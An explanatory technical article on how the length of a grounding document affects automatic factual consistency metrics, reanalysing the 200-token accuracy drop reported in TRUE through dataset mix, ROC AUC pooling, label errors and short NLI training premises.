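# How the length of the source document affects automatic factual consistency metrics

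## How factual consistency metrics work and where document length enters

An automatic factual consistency metric is a program that scores how well a document supports a text that a language model wrote from it. Developers use these metrics to compare systems that summarise articles or answer questions about a file, and to filter faulty examples out of training data. The document is called the *grounding document*, and the whole generated text is the *output*. A *claim* is one statement in the output, usually a sentence.

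Outputs tend to be short, but grounding documents range from one sentence to a whole book. *TRUE* (2022), which compared twelve metrics on eleven datasets, found that the best metrics lose accuracy once the grounding document passes about 200 tokens (a token here is roughly a word).

### Consistency and truth

*TRUE* defines an output as factually consistent only if all the factual information in it agrees with the grounding document. The definition doesn't cover opinions and small talk. In one example, a one-sentence news item reports that Phyllis Schlafly, a prominent American conservative, has died at home in Missouri at the age of 92. The one-sentence summary gives her age as 87, which makes it inconsistent even though the news item supports everything else in it.

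Consistency is judged only against the source, whether or not the source is true. If the news item had misprinted the age as 87, the same summary would be consistent but false. The opposite case, a true summary that the source doesn't support, is more common in practice. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about the race for London mayor that never gives the year of the election. A summary that dates the election to 2016 is correct, but the article doesn't support the date. In 76.9% of the opening sentences that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the rest of the article.

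Researchers disagree about whether to penalise true additions. Maynez and colleagues would accept background knowledge that improves a summary, provided it is correct. *TRUE* counts all additions as inconsistent, arguing that truth in the wider world depends on what the person judging it knows and believes. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, do the same because the additions made by summarisers at the time were usually wrong (over 90% of them, according to Maynez and colleagues). Under this strict definition, a metric has to find support for every claim in the document itself, so it has more text to search when the document is long.

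Factual consistency means agreement with the source, but papers use different terms for it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls it "faithfulness" and notes that some researchers use "factuality" to mean truth in the world, while others use it to mean agreement with the source. *TRUE* treats "faithfulness" and "factuality" as synonyms. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) distinguish between them in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*.

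### Entailment as a score

One family of metrics is based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a *premise* entails a *hypothesis*, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained these labels to their annotators with a photo caption about two dogs running through a field. If the caption is true, there must be animals outdoors (entailment), and the pets cannot be sitting on a couch (contradiction). Some puppies may or may not be running to catch a stick (neutral).

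An NLI model reads the premise and hypothesis together and produces a raw score for each label, *s*ₑ, *s*ₙ and *s*꜀. A function called softmax turns these into three positive numbers that add up to one:

p(entailment) = exp(*s*ₑ) / (exp(*s*ₑ) + exp(*s*ₙ) + exp(*s*꜀))

To turn this into a metric, one uses the grounding document as the premise and the output as the hypothesis, and takes the entailment probability as the score. For example, if the model gives the Schlafly pair raw scores of 1.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 3.0 for contradiction (invented numbers), the probabilities are 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82. The consistency score is therefore 0.11, which is suitably low. A neutral verdict lowers the score just as a contradiction does. This fits the strict definition, which also counts the unsupported "2016" as a fault.

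Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that these probabilities are not calibrated, especially on texts unlike the training data. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the model is right 80% of the time.

Still, entailment scores correlate with human judgements of faithfulness better than word overlap does. Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 for entailment, against 0.20 for the best word-overlap measure. Entailment is still used in the 2026 detector from Oukelmoun and colleagues, which has a language model split the output into claims and a small NLI model check each one. The detector then subtracts the claim's highest contradiction score from its highest entailment score.

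### Ask, answer, compare

The other family works through questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built an early example named QAGS, which has three stages:

1. *Ask*: a model generates questions from the output.
2. *Answer*: a second model answers each question twice, once from the output and once from the grounding document.
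3. *Compare*: the metric measures how far the two answers overlap, and averages over the questions.

The worked example for QAGS uses a rugby league report in which Joel Moon scores his first try of the season, but the summary credits Kevin Sinfield. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" gets different answers from the report and the summary, so it scores zero. A question about the number of matches gets "six matches" from both and scores one. A third question is based on something the summary garbled and has no answer in the report. If an unanswerable question counts as zero, the average for the three is one third. QAGS normally uses twenty questions per summary.

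Early evidence for this approach was mixed. Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, nearly twice that of the best word-overlap measure, but only 0.17 on the terser BBC summaries. Maynez and colleagues tested their own question-answering metric on BBC summaries and got 0.04. The models behind these metrics then improved, and in *TRUE* the best metrics from the two families scored within a point of each other on average.

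### Three ways to feed in a document

Both families need the grounding document as input, and they can process a long one in several ways. End-to-end scoring gives the model the whole document in one pass. Sentence-level aggregation, the approach of Laban and colleagues, scores each document sentence against each claim and combines the scores into one. Chunk scoring splits the document into passages of several sentences and scores each passage. Systems can also mix these methods. For example, Oukelmoun and colleagues score every claim against the whole document and against its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths.

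### Tokens, words and input limits

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into *subword tokens*, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) measured about 1.3 tokens per English word for a 2025 tokenizer from OpenAI. Other languages can need many more tokens per word, with Czech and Polish at 2.2 to 3.7 depending on the tokenizer. The English ratio also holds for whole books. The 67 books collected for *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) average 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens.

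Papers on consistency metrics measure length in different units. The photo captions used as premises in Bowman and colleagues' corpus average 14.1 tokens by their own count and 16.9 by Schuster and colleagues' subword count. *TRUE* counts tokens before subword splitting because its metrics use different tokenizers. Its 200 tokens are therefore close to 200 words, or about 260 subword tokens, which is eight or nine sentences of news text.

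Some reported lengths differ for reasons other than units. *TRUE* lists an average of 318 tokens and a maximum of 360 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles in the QAGS dataset, while Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the articles in the same dataset as 700 to 800 words long. A maximum so close to the average suggests that the dataset holds shortened copies and the larger figure describes the original articles.

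Every model also has an *input limit*, the largest number of tokens it can take in one pass. Schuster and colleagues gave 512 as typical in 2022. The limit applies to subword tokens, and the output has to fit in beside the document, so 512 tokens leave room for fewer than 400 words of English. Software usually handles longer inputs by *truncation*, cutting off whatever exceeds the limit, normally the end of the document. A claim whose support was in the lost part then looks unsupported. Limits were low partly because the computation in a standard Transformer (the network design behind nearly all these models) grows with the square of the input length. The largest models in *TRUE* took up to 2,048 tokens, which is enough for every document in the collection outside one dataset, whose longest article has 10,315.

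Input limits have since loosened for large general-purpose models. Those that Karpinska and colleagues tested in 2024 had limits of 128,000 to 10 million tokens. The experiments in *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) include whole novels of 70,000 to 746,000 tokens, without truncation. A model that can take in a whole document may still judge factual consistency incorrectly.

Real grounding documents vary widely in length. In *TRUE*, the facts behind dialogue replies average 23 to 26 tokens and the news articles 318 to 548, depending on the dataset. The non-disclosure agreements in *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) average 2,254 tokens and range from 336 to 11,503; 86% of them exceed a 512-token limit. Other contracts are longer. The 510 commercial agreements in *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) fill 9,283 pages, about 18 each, and some run past a hundred. *A Stylometric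 Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 65,136 tokens for *The Great Gatsby* and 285,066 for *Moby-Dick*.

| Grounding document | Average length | Multiple of 200 words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact behind a dialogue reply | 23–26 words | about 0.1 | *TRUE* |
| News article | 318–548 words | 1.6–2.7 | *TRUE* |
| Non-disclosure agreement | 2,254 subword tokens (about 1,700 words) | about 9 | Koreeda and Manning |
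| Novel | 98,587 words | about 490 | Karpinska and colleagues |

A text of 200 tokens is shorter than a typical news article. A cutoff at that length also tends to separate kinds of text, because no dialogue fact in *TRUE* exceeds 174 tokens, while the average article in each of its summarisation datasets exceeds 300.

### Grading a metric

To find out how accurate a metric is, researchers run it on outputs that people have already labelled consistent or inconsistent. Take six invented examples:

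| Output | Human label | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | consistent | 0.95 |
| B | consistent | 0.90 |
| C | consistent | 0.70 |
| D | consistent | 0.05 |
| E | inconsistent | 0.60 |
| F | inconsistent | 0.10 |

Output D is the sort of case that truncation can produce, a supported claim whose evidence never reached the model.

*ROC AUC* is the chance that the metric scores a random consistent example above a random inconsistent one. Four consistent and two inconsistent examples make eight pairs. A, B and C each beat both E and F, which is six wins, and D loses to both. The ROC AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (Papers often multiply by 100. The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from an equivalent calculation, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every possible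 threshold and takes the area under the curve.)

*Balanced accuracy* needs a threshold, because it grades yes-or-no decisions. It is the average of the accuracy on consistent examples and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (consistent examples accepted / all consistent examples + inconsistent examples rejected / all inconsistent examples)

With the threshold at 0.5, the metric accepts A, B, C and E. It is right on three of the four consistent examples and one of the two inconsistent ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.625. Its plain accuracy is four out of six, but a metric that accepts everything would match that, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for this reason. The share of consistent summaries in their datasets ranges from 6% to 91%, and on the most lopsided ones a metric could score high on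 plain accuracy by always giving the same answer.

The choice of threshold can change balanced accuracy substantially even when the scores stay the same. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.65 makes the metric reject E and raises balanced accuracy to 0.875. Laban and colleagues tune the threshold for each dataset on separate validation examples. Oukelmoun and colleagues, who report measures other than balanced accuracy, use 0.5 for every dataset.

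The two measures can also react differently to document length. If longer documents halved every score in the table, the order of the six examples would stay the same and ROC AUC would still be 0.75. But every score would be below the 0.5 threshold, so the metric would label every output inconsistent and balanced accuracy would fall to 0.5. A drop in balanced accuracy on long documents may therefore reflect only a threshold set on short ones. A drop in ROC AUC, measured among documents of similar length, means that the metric has become worse at telling consistent outputs from inconsistent ones. The 200-token result in *TRUE* uses ROC AUC.

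## The 2022 finding that accuracy falls beyond about 200 tokens

The 200-token figure comes from one short analysis in *TRUE*. The researchers expected entailment and question-answering models to struggle with long inputs, so they checked how ROC AUC changed with the length of the grounding document for the three metrics with the best overall scores.

One of the three is an NLI model with 11 billion parameters that reads the whole document end to end. Another is Q², a question-answering metric built from models of the same size. The last is SummaC-ZS, a version of the sentence-level method of Laban and colleagues. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

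1. They pooled ten of the eleven datasets. They left out VitaminC, a fact-checking set, because its 63,054 examples outnumber the other ten sets combined (42,067) and might have distorted the result.
2. They sorted the pooled examples into six bins by document length.
3. They drew 1,000 examples from each bin.
4. They computed the ROC AUC of each metric within each bin.

All three metrics scored lower on documents longer than 200 tokens, even SummaC-ZS, which Laban and colleagues designed for longer texts. But the decline was moderate, and the NLI model and Q² still scored above 0.825 on documents of more than 500 tokens, the longest bin. These scores surprised the researchers because both metrics process the whole document at once.

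With 1,000 examples per bin, a third of them consistent, and an AUC around 0.85, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Gaps between neighbouring bins could easily be that small. The researchers presumably ran all three metrics on the same samples, so a sample that happened to be hard would have lowered all three scores together. But chance is a poor explanation for a decline that continues over several bins. A more serious problem is that the long and short bins contain different kinds of examples.

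### The task changes where accuracy falls

The ten datasets cover four kinds of text. PAWS contains paraphrases of Wikipedia sentences. BEGIN, DialFact and a dataset that shares its name with the Q² metric contain dialogue replies based on Wikipedia passages. FEVER contains short claims that annotators wrote about Wikipedia. The other five contain news summaries, nearly all machine-written. MNBM, from Maynez and colleagues, uses BBC articles, and SummEval uses CNN and Daily Mail articles. FRANK combines the BBC and CNN/Daily Mail sources, while QAGS has a separate dataset for each. The last three columns give ROC AUC.

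| Dataset | Examples | Median document length (range) | Consistent | NLI model | Q² | SummaC-ZS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 8,000 | 21 (5–37) | 44.2% | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.882 |
| Q² dialogues | 1,088 | 21 (6–71) | 57.7% | 0.727 | 0.809 | 0.774 |
| DialFact | 8,689 | 22 (4–174) | 38.5% | 0.777 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| BEGIN | 836 | 23 (7–64) | 33.7% | 0.826 | 0.797 | 0.820 |
| FEVER | 18,209 | 44 (8–286) | 35.1% | 0.932 | 0.884 | 0.932 |
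| MNBM (BBC) | 2,500 | 287 (8–10,315) | 10.2% | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.713 |
| QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | 235 | 325 (73–360) | 48.1% | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.809 |
| QAGS (BBC) | 239 | 339 (218–520) | 48.5% | 0.838 | 0.709 | 0.781 |
| SummEval | 1,600 | 367 (100–540) | 81.6% | 0.805 | 0.788 | 0.817 |
| FRANK | 671 | 550 (102–1,005) | 33.2% | 0.894 | 0.878 | 0.891 |

*TRUE* publishes these figures but does not use them to work out what each length bin contains. The reanalysis below does, and its conclusions do not appear in *TRUE*.

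No dialogue or paraphrase document exceeds 174 tokens and no FEVER document exceeds 286, so every example with a longer document is a news summary. Between about 72 and 200 tokens, most examples probably come from FEVER. PAWS, BEGIN and the Q² dialogues have no documents that long, and DialFact has few, since its average is 26. FEVER's documents have a median of 44 tokens and an average of 59, so the longer half must average at least 74, which probably puts thousands of examples in this range. The news sets have only 5,245 examples in total, and more than half have documents longer than 286 tokens.

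FEVER is also the easiest of the ten sets for the NLI model, and the second easiest for Q². Many of its false claims are obvious. In one example, the evidence describes Ron Weasley as a character in the Harry Potter series, and the claim describes him as a president. Errors in news summaries can be much subtler. In an example from *TRUE*, French police question a presidential candidate and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary is nearly all correct, but it changes the allegation to one that she "worked illegally".

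Averaging the AUCs of the individual datasets gives an idea of how much of the fall this change of material could explain.

| Metric | Dialogue and paraphrase (4 sets) | FEVER | News summaries (5 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.799 | 0.932 | 0.827 |
| Q² | 0.841 | 0.884 | 0.779 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.829 | 0.932 | 0.802 |

Each metric scores 0.10 to 0.13 lower on news summaries than on FEVER. But the NLI model scores slightly higher on news summaries than on dialogue and paraphrase, even though the news articles are at least twelve times as long. Without FEVER, then, the tables show no drop with length for that metric. Q² and SummaC-ZS score 0.06 and 0.03 lower on news than on those shorter sets. Length may be the reason, or news summaries may be harder for these metrics for other reasons.

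SummaC-ZS's score of 0.932 on FEVER also partly reflects familiarity with the data, because its underlying NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. The researchers recognised this and excluded both datasets from their overall averages. Their length analysis excludes only VitaminC, so FEVER raises SummaC-ZS's scores in the short bins and makes its decline look steeper than it should.

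Among the five news datasets, all three metrics score lowest on MNBM, which has the shortest median document, and highest on FRANK, which has the longest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if length itself reduced accuracy. Five datasets are too few to prove that length is harmless, but the results suggest that other differences matter more. The two QAGS datasets also suggest this. The same team annotated both, about half of the summaries in each are consistent, and their median documents differ by only 14 tokens, yet Q² scores 0.835 on the CNN and Daily Mail set and 0.709 on the BBC set.

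The outputs also differ in length. A FEVER claim averages 8 tokens and a dialogue reply 14 to 17, while the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles in QAGS and SummEval average 49 and 63. One wrong detail makes a whole output inconsistent, and a metric can more easily miss that detail in a long summary. Q² and SummaC-ZS both average over parts of the output, and the researchers note that this can give a high score to a text that is wrong in only one small part. Longer summaries may therefore explain some of the decline in the bins with long sources.

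### How pooling distorts ROC AUC

Each bin mixes examples from several datasets, and ROC AUC behaves oddly on mixtures. Take two invented datasets. Set A has 8 consistent and 2 inconsistent examples, and a metric gives all ten a score of 0.8. Set B has 1 consistent and 9 inconsistent examples, all scored 0.2. The metric is useless within either set, because every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. Pooling the two sets gives 9 × 11 = 99 pairs:

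| Consistent example from | Inconsistent example from | Pairs | Wins (a tie counts as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 16 | 8 |
| A | B | 72 | 72 |
| B | A | 2 | 0 |
| B | B | 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 99 | 84.5 |

The pooled AUC is 84.5/99, or about 0.85. The metric only tells the two datasets apart, but this raises the pooled AUC because most of the consistent examples are in A. Swapping the scores, so that A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.8, would lower the pooled AUC to about 0.15. Pooling can therefore raise or lower the AUC.

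*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, gives the general formula. With two datasets it has four terms:

AUC = *a*₁*a*₀·AUC(A,A) + *a*₁*b*₀·AUC(A,B) + *b*₁*a*₀·AUC(B,A) + *b*₁*b*₀·AUC(B,B)

Here *a*₁ is the share of all consistent examples that come from A, *a*₀ is the share of all inconsistent examples that come from A, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the same shares for B. AUC(A,B) is the chance that a consistent example from A scores higher than an inconsistent one from B. In the example, *a*₁*b*₀ is 8/9 × 9/11, so 73% of the weight goes to AUC(A,B), which compares examples from different datasets.

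This also happens with real data. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect breast cancer and tested it on American and British exams. It scored 0.838 on the American exams, 0.892 on the British ones and 0.945 on the two combined. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American exams and 31.4% of the British ones, and the model gave British exams higher cancer scores whether or not they showed cancer.

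The longest bin in *TRUE* also mixes datasets with different shares of consistent summaries. If it starts at around 500 tokens, it holds mostly FRANK and MNBM, because documents in SummEval and the BBC part of QAGS have at most 540 and 520 tokens, respectively. In FRANK, 33.2% of summaries are consistent, compared with 10.2% in MNBM. If each supplies 500 examples at these rates, FRANK contributes 166 consistent and 334 inconsistent summaries, and MNBM contributes 51 and 449. Of all pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent summary, 54% then combine the two datasets, and 44% match a consistent FRANK summary with an inconsistent MNBM one.

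A metric will rank most of those pairs correctly if it tends to score FRANK summaries higher. It probably does, because FRANK summaries share more words with their articles. On a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, even the inconsistent FRANK summaries average 0.103, compared with 0.079 for the consistent MNBM summaries, though some of that gap arises because FRANK summaries are about twice as long. The pooled AUC could therefore be higher than the average of the separate AUCs. Q², for example, has AUCs of 0.878 and 0.687 on the two datasets, which average 0.78. If, hypothetically, it correctly ranked 95% of the pairs with a consistent FRANK summary and an inconsistent MNBM one, and 65% of the reverse pairs, its pooled AUC would be 0.86.

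The imbalance is even greater between 200 and 500 tokens, because those bins combine MNBM with SummEval, where 81.6% of examples are consistent. The short datasets are more alike, with 33.7% to 57.7% of examples consistent, so pooling can't raise their scores as much. The change of task therefore makes length look more harmful than it is, while pooling probably makes the long bins look better than they should. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. Pooling may also have contributed to FRANK's high score, since FRANK combines CNN and Daily Mail summaries with BBC ones.

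Pooled AUC still suits a score that has to rank examples from different tasks against each other, while an average of separate AUCs suits rankings within each task, as *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) points out. A developer who filters dialogue replies and news summaries with a single threshold needs to know how the metric behaves on the mixture, but the result holds only for that mixture. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, using 11,019 saved answers from four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on every task but lost to it on some mixture of the four. The reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method's scores to have the same spread on every task.

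The obvious fix is to compare short and long documents within one dataset. MNBM's documents have a wide enough range, from 8 to 10,315 tokens, but only about 255 of its 2,500 summaries are consistent. Six equal bins would have about 42 consistent summaries each, and the 95% margin of error on each AUC would be around 0.08, which is too large to detect a decline of a few hundredths.

### Wrong labels

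Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes in the long bins may be mistakes by the human annotators. *TRUE* reports that a manual reading of 80 examples that all three metrics had misclassified found wrong labels in 35. Where only one or two of the metrics had failed, 27 labels out of 100 were wrong. In a random sample of 100 examples, only 10 were wrong, so the paper concludes that the high error rates are specific to the hard examples and don't apply to the datasets in general.

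Even a 10% error rate has a visible effect on AUC. Suppose that a share *α* of the examples labelled consistent are really inconsistent, that a share *β* of those labelled inconsistent are really consistent, and that these errors have nothing to do with the metric's scores. Then:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − *α* − *β*)

With *α* and *β* both at 0.1, a perfect metric would score only 0.90. If every length bin had the same error rate, this would lower the whole curve without creating a false decline, but error rates differ between datasets.

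Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, rechecked 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE*. Four language models relabelled the examples as a group, and two experts reviewed every case where the group disagreed with the original label. In one such case, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled inconsistent with a document that calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The experts found wrong labels in 6.2% of the sample from PAWS, 8.1% from VitaminC, 16.9% from MNBM and 21.2% from BEGIN. These figures may be too low, because nobody reviewed the labels that the models agreed with.

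Label errors also affect datasets of short documents. If the errors fell evenly on both labels, a perfect metric would score only 0.79 on BEGIN, whose documents never exceed 64 tokens. It would score about 0.94 on PAWS and 0.83 on MNBM, a difference that would look like a sharp loss of accuracy on long documents. How much label errors affect the 200-token result depends heavily on FEVER, which Nahum and colleagues did not recheck. If FEVER's labels are fairly clean, label errors alone would make the score fall from FEVER to MNBM.

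Results on MNBM call for particular caution because so few of its summaries are labeled consistent. In the sample of 160, about 17 had that label, while 27 labels were wrong. At least 10 of the wrong labels must therefore be on summaries labeled inconsistent. Correcting those alone would increase the number of consistent examples by more than half, and the AUC on this dataset could change considerably.

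### From 200 tokens to 100-word chunks

Later researchers have cited the result when deciding how to split documents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, wanted to measure whether a summary of several reviews, tweets or news articles covers opposing views evenly. To find which documents support each summary sentence, they divided each document into chunks, had an NLI model score every chunk against the sentence, and kept the highest score.

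To choose a chunk size, they measured how often the model could identify a source document for a summary sentence:

| Model that wrote the summaries | Single sentences | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama2-7b | 72.5% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 78.8% | 64.2% |

They chose 100-word chunks and described the result as consistent with *TRUE*. The agreement is loose, because chunks of 100 and 200 words perform almost identically and the large drop comes only at 400. The reviews and tweets average between 17 and 40 words, so most fit into a 50-word chunk and larger chunks make no difference to them. The drop must come mainly from the two sets of news articles, which average 240 and 436 words.

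In one respect this is better evidence about length than the bins in *TRUE*, because the summaries and documents stay the same while the chunk size changes. Truncation can't explain much of the drop either, because a 400-word chunk is about 520 subword tokens, only slightly over this NLI model's limit of 512.

But the test did not check how often the NLI model would accept an unsupported sentence. Li and colleagues assumed that language models make few factual errors, so they treated the summary sentences as supported and counted how many the NLI model could match to a document. Keeping the highest score favours small chunks in such a test, because each extra chunk is another chance of a high score, whether or not the chunk supports the sentence. Longer chunks might also lower all scores alike, which would reduce the number of matches without harming the ranking.

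### What a clean test of length needs

To show that length itself lowers accuracy, an experiment has to keep the claim and its evidence the same and vary only the text around them. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, fault earlier studies of long inputs for changing the task along with the length. They set out three conditions for isolating length:

1. The relevant passages stay the same in every version of an example.
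2. The added text, or padding, doesn't contradict or interfere with those passages.
3. The experimenter controls where the relevant passages appear.

They also ask for padding that reads naturally, at least within each paragraph, because users wouldn't submit a string of unrelated sentences. In their experiments, they padded with copies of the relevant paragraphs, paragraphs from other examples of the same task, and passages from books. They placed the relevant paragraphs at the beginning, in the middle, or at the end, or scattered them through the padding.

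The news item about Phyllis Schlafly shows how this would work for a consistency metric. One summary gives her age as 92, which the item supports, and another gives it as 87. An experimenter could set the item among paragraphs from other news stories to make documents of 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, then use the metric to score both summaries against each document. With several hundred such pairs, the AUC at every length would be based on the same summaries, evidence and labels, and 50% of the examples would be consistent. Any label errors would also be the same at every length, so they couldn't create a false decline.

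Padding a source document can change whether a summary is consistent with it. The summary that dated the London mayoral election to 2016 was inconsistent only because the article never gave the year. If a padding paragraph mentions a 2016 election for London mayor, it supports the claim and makes the label wrong. Levy and colleagues guarded against a related problem by excluding paragraphs that named anyone mentioned in the relevant passages. The padded document also has to fit within the model's input limit, or the experiment will measure the effect of truncation. Reporting balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold alongside ROC AUC would show whether the scores had merely shifted.

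Padding a short document with unrelated text does not reproduce the repetition found in real long documents. A long company report returns to the same people and figures, and a metric can match a claim about one year's profit to another year's figure. An experimenter could preserve this difficulty by starting with a real long document and deleting paragraphs irrelevant to the claim. For supported claims, someone would first have to find all the evidence, which is slow in long documents. Unsupported claims are easier because deleting text cannot normally create support for them.

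Controlled experiments of this kind have found that input length affects how accurately language models answer questions. The average accuracy of the five models that Levy and colleagues tested fell from 0.92 to 0.68 as the input grew to 3,000 tokens. More recent models lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding text around the same mathematics problems lowered the scores of four models by 9% to 15%.

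## Why entailment models lose accuracy on long premises

An NLI model can do badly on a long document because it was trained on much shorter texts, because the evidence lies beyond its input limit, or because the rest of the document interferes with its prediction. Long documents also tend to come with long outputs, which are harder to check whatever the length of the source. Most plots of accuracy against source length don't separate these causes.

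### Short premises in training

The standard NLI datasets consist of very short texts. Schuster and colleagues trained one model on five of them and listed their lengths in subword tokens:

| Dataset | Average premise | Range of the middle 80% | Average hypothesis | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the photo captions of Bowman and colleagues) | 17 | 9–27 | 9.5 | 550,152 |
| MNLI | 28 | 9–50 | 13.2 | 392,702 |
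| VitaminC | 43 | 19–72 | 18.2 | 370,653 |
| FEVER | 48 | 21–82 | 12.5 | 178,059 |
| ANLI | 80 | 53–111 | 13.3 | 162,865 |

The average premise across all five datasets has about 35 tokens, and even in ANLI, 90% of premises have at most 111. The threshold in *TRUE* is higher, at about 260 subword tokens.

Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, tested whether longer training premises help. They made long-premise data by converting four reading-comprehension tests. Each passage became a premise, and each question was combined with an answer option to form a hypothesis, which was labelled as entailed if the answer was right. In one passage, a father and son bring home fish that a stranger gave them and pretend to have caught it, until the mother asks how they managed to freeze it on the way. One hypothesis, made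 from a question about why the trip became a family legend, states that the two made fools of themselves in front of her. A reader has to combine several sentences to infer this.

The researchers then trained copies of RoBERTa, an encoder (a model that classifies text instead of generating it) with a limit of 512 tokens. They trained one copy on MNLI and each of the others on one converted test. Each copy checked sentences from machine-written summaries against whole news articles, which average 546 words.

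| Training data | Average premise (words) | Training items | Balanced accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 22 | 392,702 pairs | 51.9% |
| CosmosQA | 75 | 23,766 questions | 56.0% |
| DREAM | 110 | 6,116 questions | 75.7% |
| MultiRC | 252 | 27,243 question–answer pairs | 82.0% |
| RACE | 271 | 87,866 questions | 86.6% |

In every row, accuracy rises with the length of the training premises. The amount of data can't explain this, because MNLI is the largest set even if every answer option in RACE is counted separately (about 351,000), and the model trained on it hardly beats guessing. That model could still judge the claims when it was given the articles one sentence at a time, scoring 69.9%.

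Still, the datasets differ in more than length. Reading tests require a model to combine sentences and work out whom a pronoun refers to, and MNLI's single-sentence premises give little practice at either. The experiment therefore shows that training on passages helps, but not whether the model learned to handle longer text or to reason across sentences.

Mishra and colleagues also plotted accuracy against premise length. On the summary-checking data, the MNLI model's accuracy fell much more steeply than the RACE model's once articles passed 200 words. Both models have the same input limit, so truncation can't explain the difference. The plot for the reading tests looks similar, with a sharp fall for the MNLI model beyond 150 words, but it is weaker evidence because it pools all four tests, including RACE itself, and most of the longer passages probably come from RACE and MultiRC. The MNLI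 model also got its lowest score on the test with the shortest passages, CosmosQA (38.1%, where guessing gets 33.3%), so the type of question matters too.

Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) found the same ordering with a different dataset, DocNLI, which they built from ANLI, SQuAD (a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and three collections of news articles with human-written summaries. They used those summaries as the entailed examples. To make non-entailed examples, they replaced eight words, swapped five names or dates, or had a language model rewrite one sentence. They tested RoBERTa-large on questions about short stories, without training it on the stories. It answered 70.7% correctly when trained on MNLI, 78.7% when trained on ANLI and 85.8% when trained on DocNLI. On FEVER, where the evidence is a handful of sentences, the three versions scored within about two points of each other.

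*LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) allows a cleaner comparison because it pairs the same claims with both short and long premises. The claims come from American court opinions, where a judge who cites an earlier case often adds a few words in brackets about what it established. Bruno and Roth used these words as the hypothesis, the cited pages as a short premise, and the whole majority opinion as a long one. They made contradictions by adding or removing a "not", and neutral examples by pairing the claim with a similar but unrelated case. In the part of the dataset they tested, the median short premise has 711 subword tokens, already well past the threshold in *TRUE*, and the median long premise has 2,339.

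One study trained each of 21 three-label models separately on short and long premises, then tested both versions on long premises. Training on long premises raised accuracy for 20 of the 21 models, by 4 to 16 percentage points. The exception learned poorly from the long premises and got only 51% right. Since the claims and cases were the same, this is good evidence that training on short text does not fully prepare a model for long text, at least in law.

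### Evidence beyond the input limit

DocNLI also provides the best-known evidence on truncation. Yin and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "entailed" verdicts that are right) and recall *R* (the share of entailed pairs that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Only about 12% of the test pairs are entailed, so guessing gets an F1 of 0.20.

Schuster and colleagues tested their model, trained only on the short premises in the first table, on whole DocNLI documents. They looked at the 5,932 examples with claims of at most 20 tokens, to keep the claims simple. F1 stayed high on premises far longer than those in training, then fell sharply around the input limit. They place the drop beyond 400 tokens, or about 300 words. On premises of more than 512 tokens, F1 was only 0.21, and scoring the document sentence by sentence roughly doubled it.

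This doesn't fit easily with the 200-word figure. If unfamiliar length were enough to cause the decline in *TRUE*, this model's performance should have dropped well before 400 tokens. Truncation can't explain the decline in *TRUE* either, because nearly every document fit within the NLI model's input limit. One difference is that *TRUE* did not limit the length of the claims, and its long documents came with long summaries.

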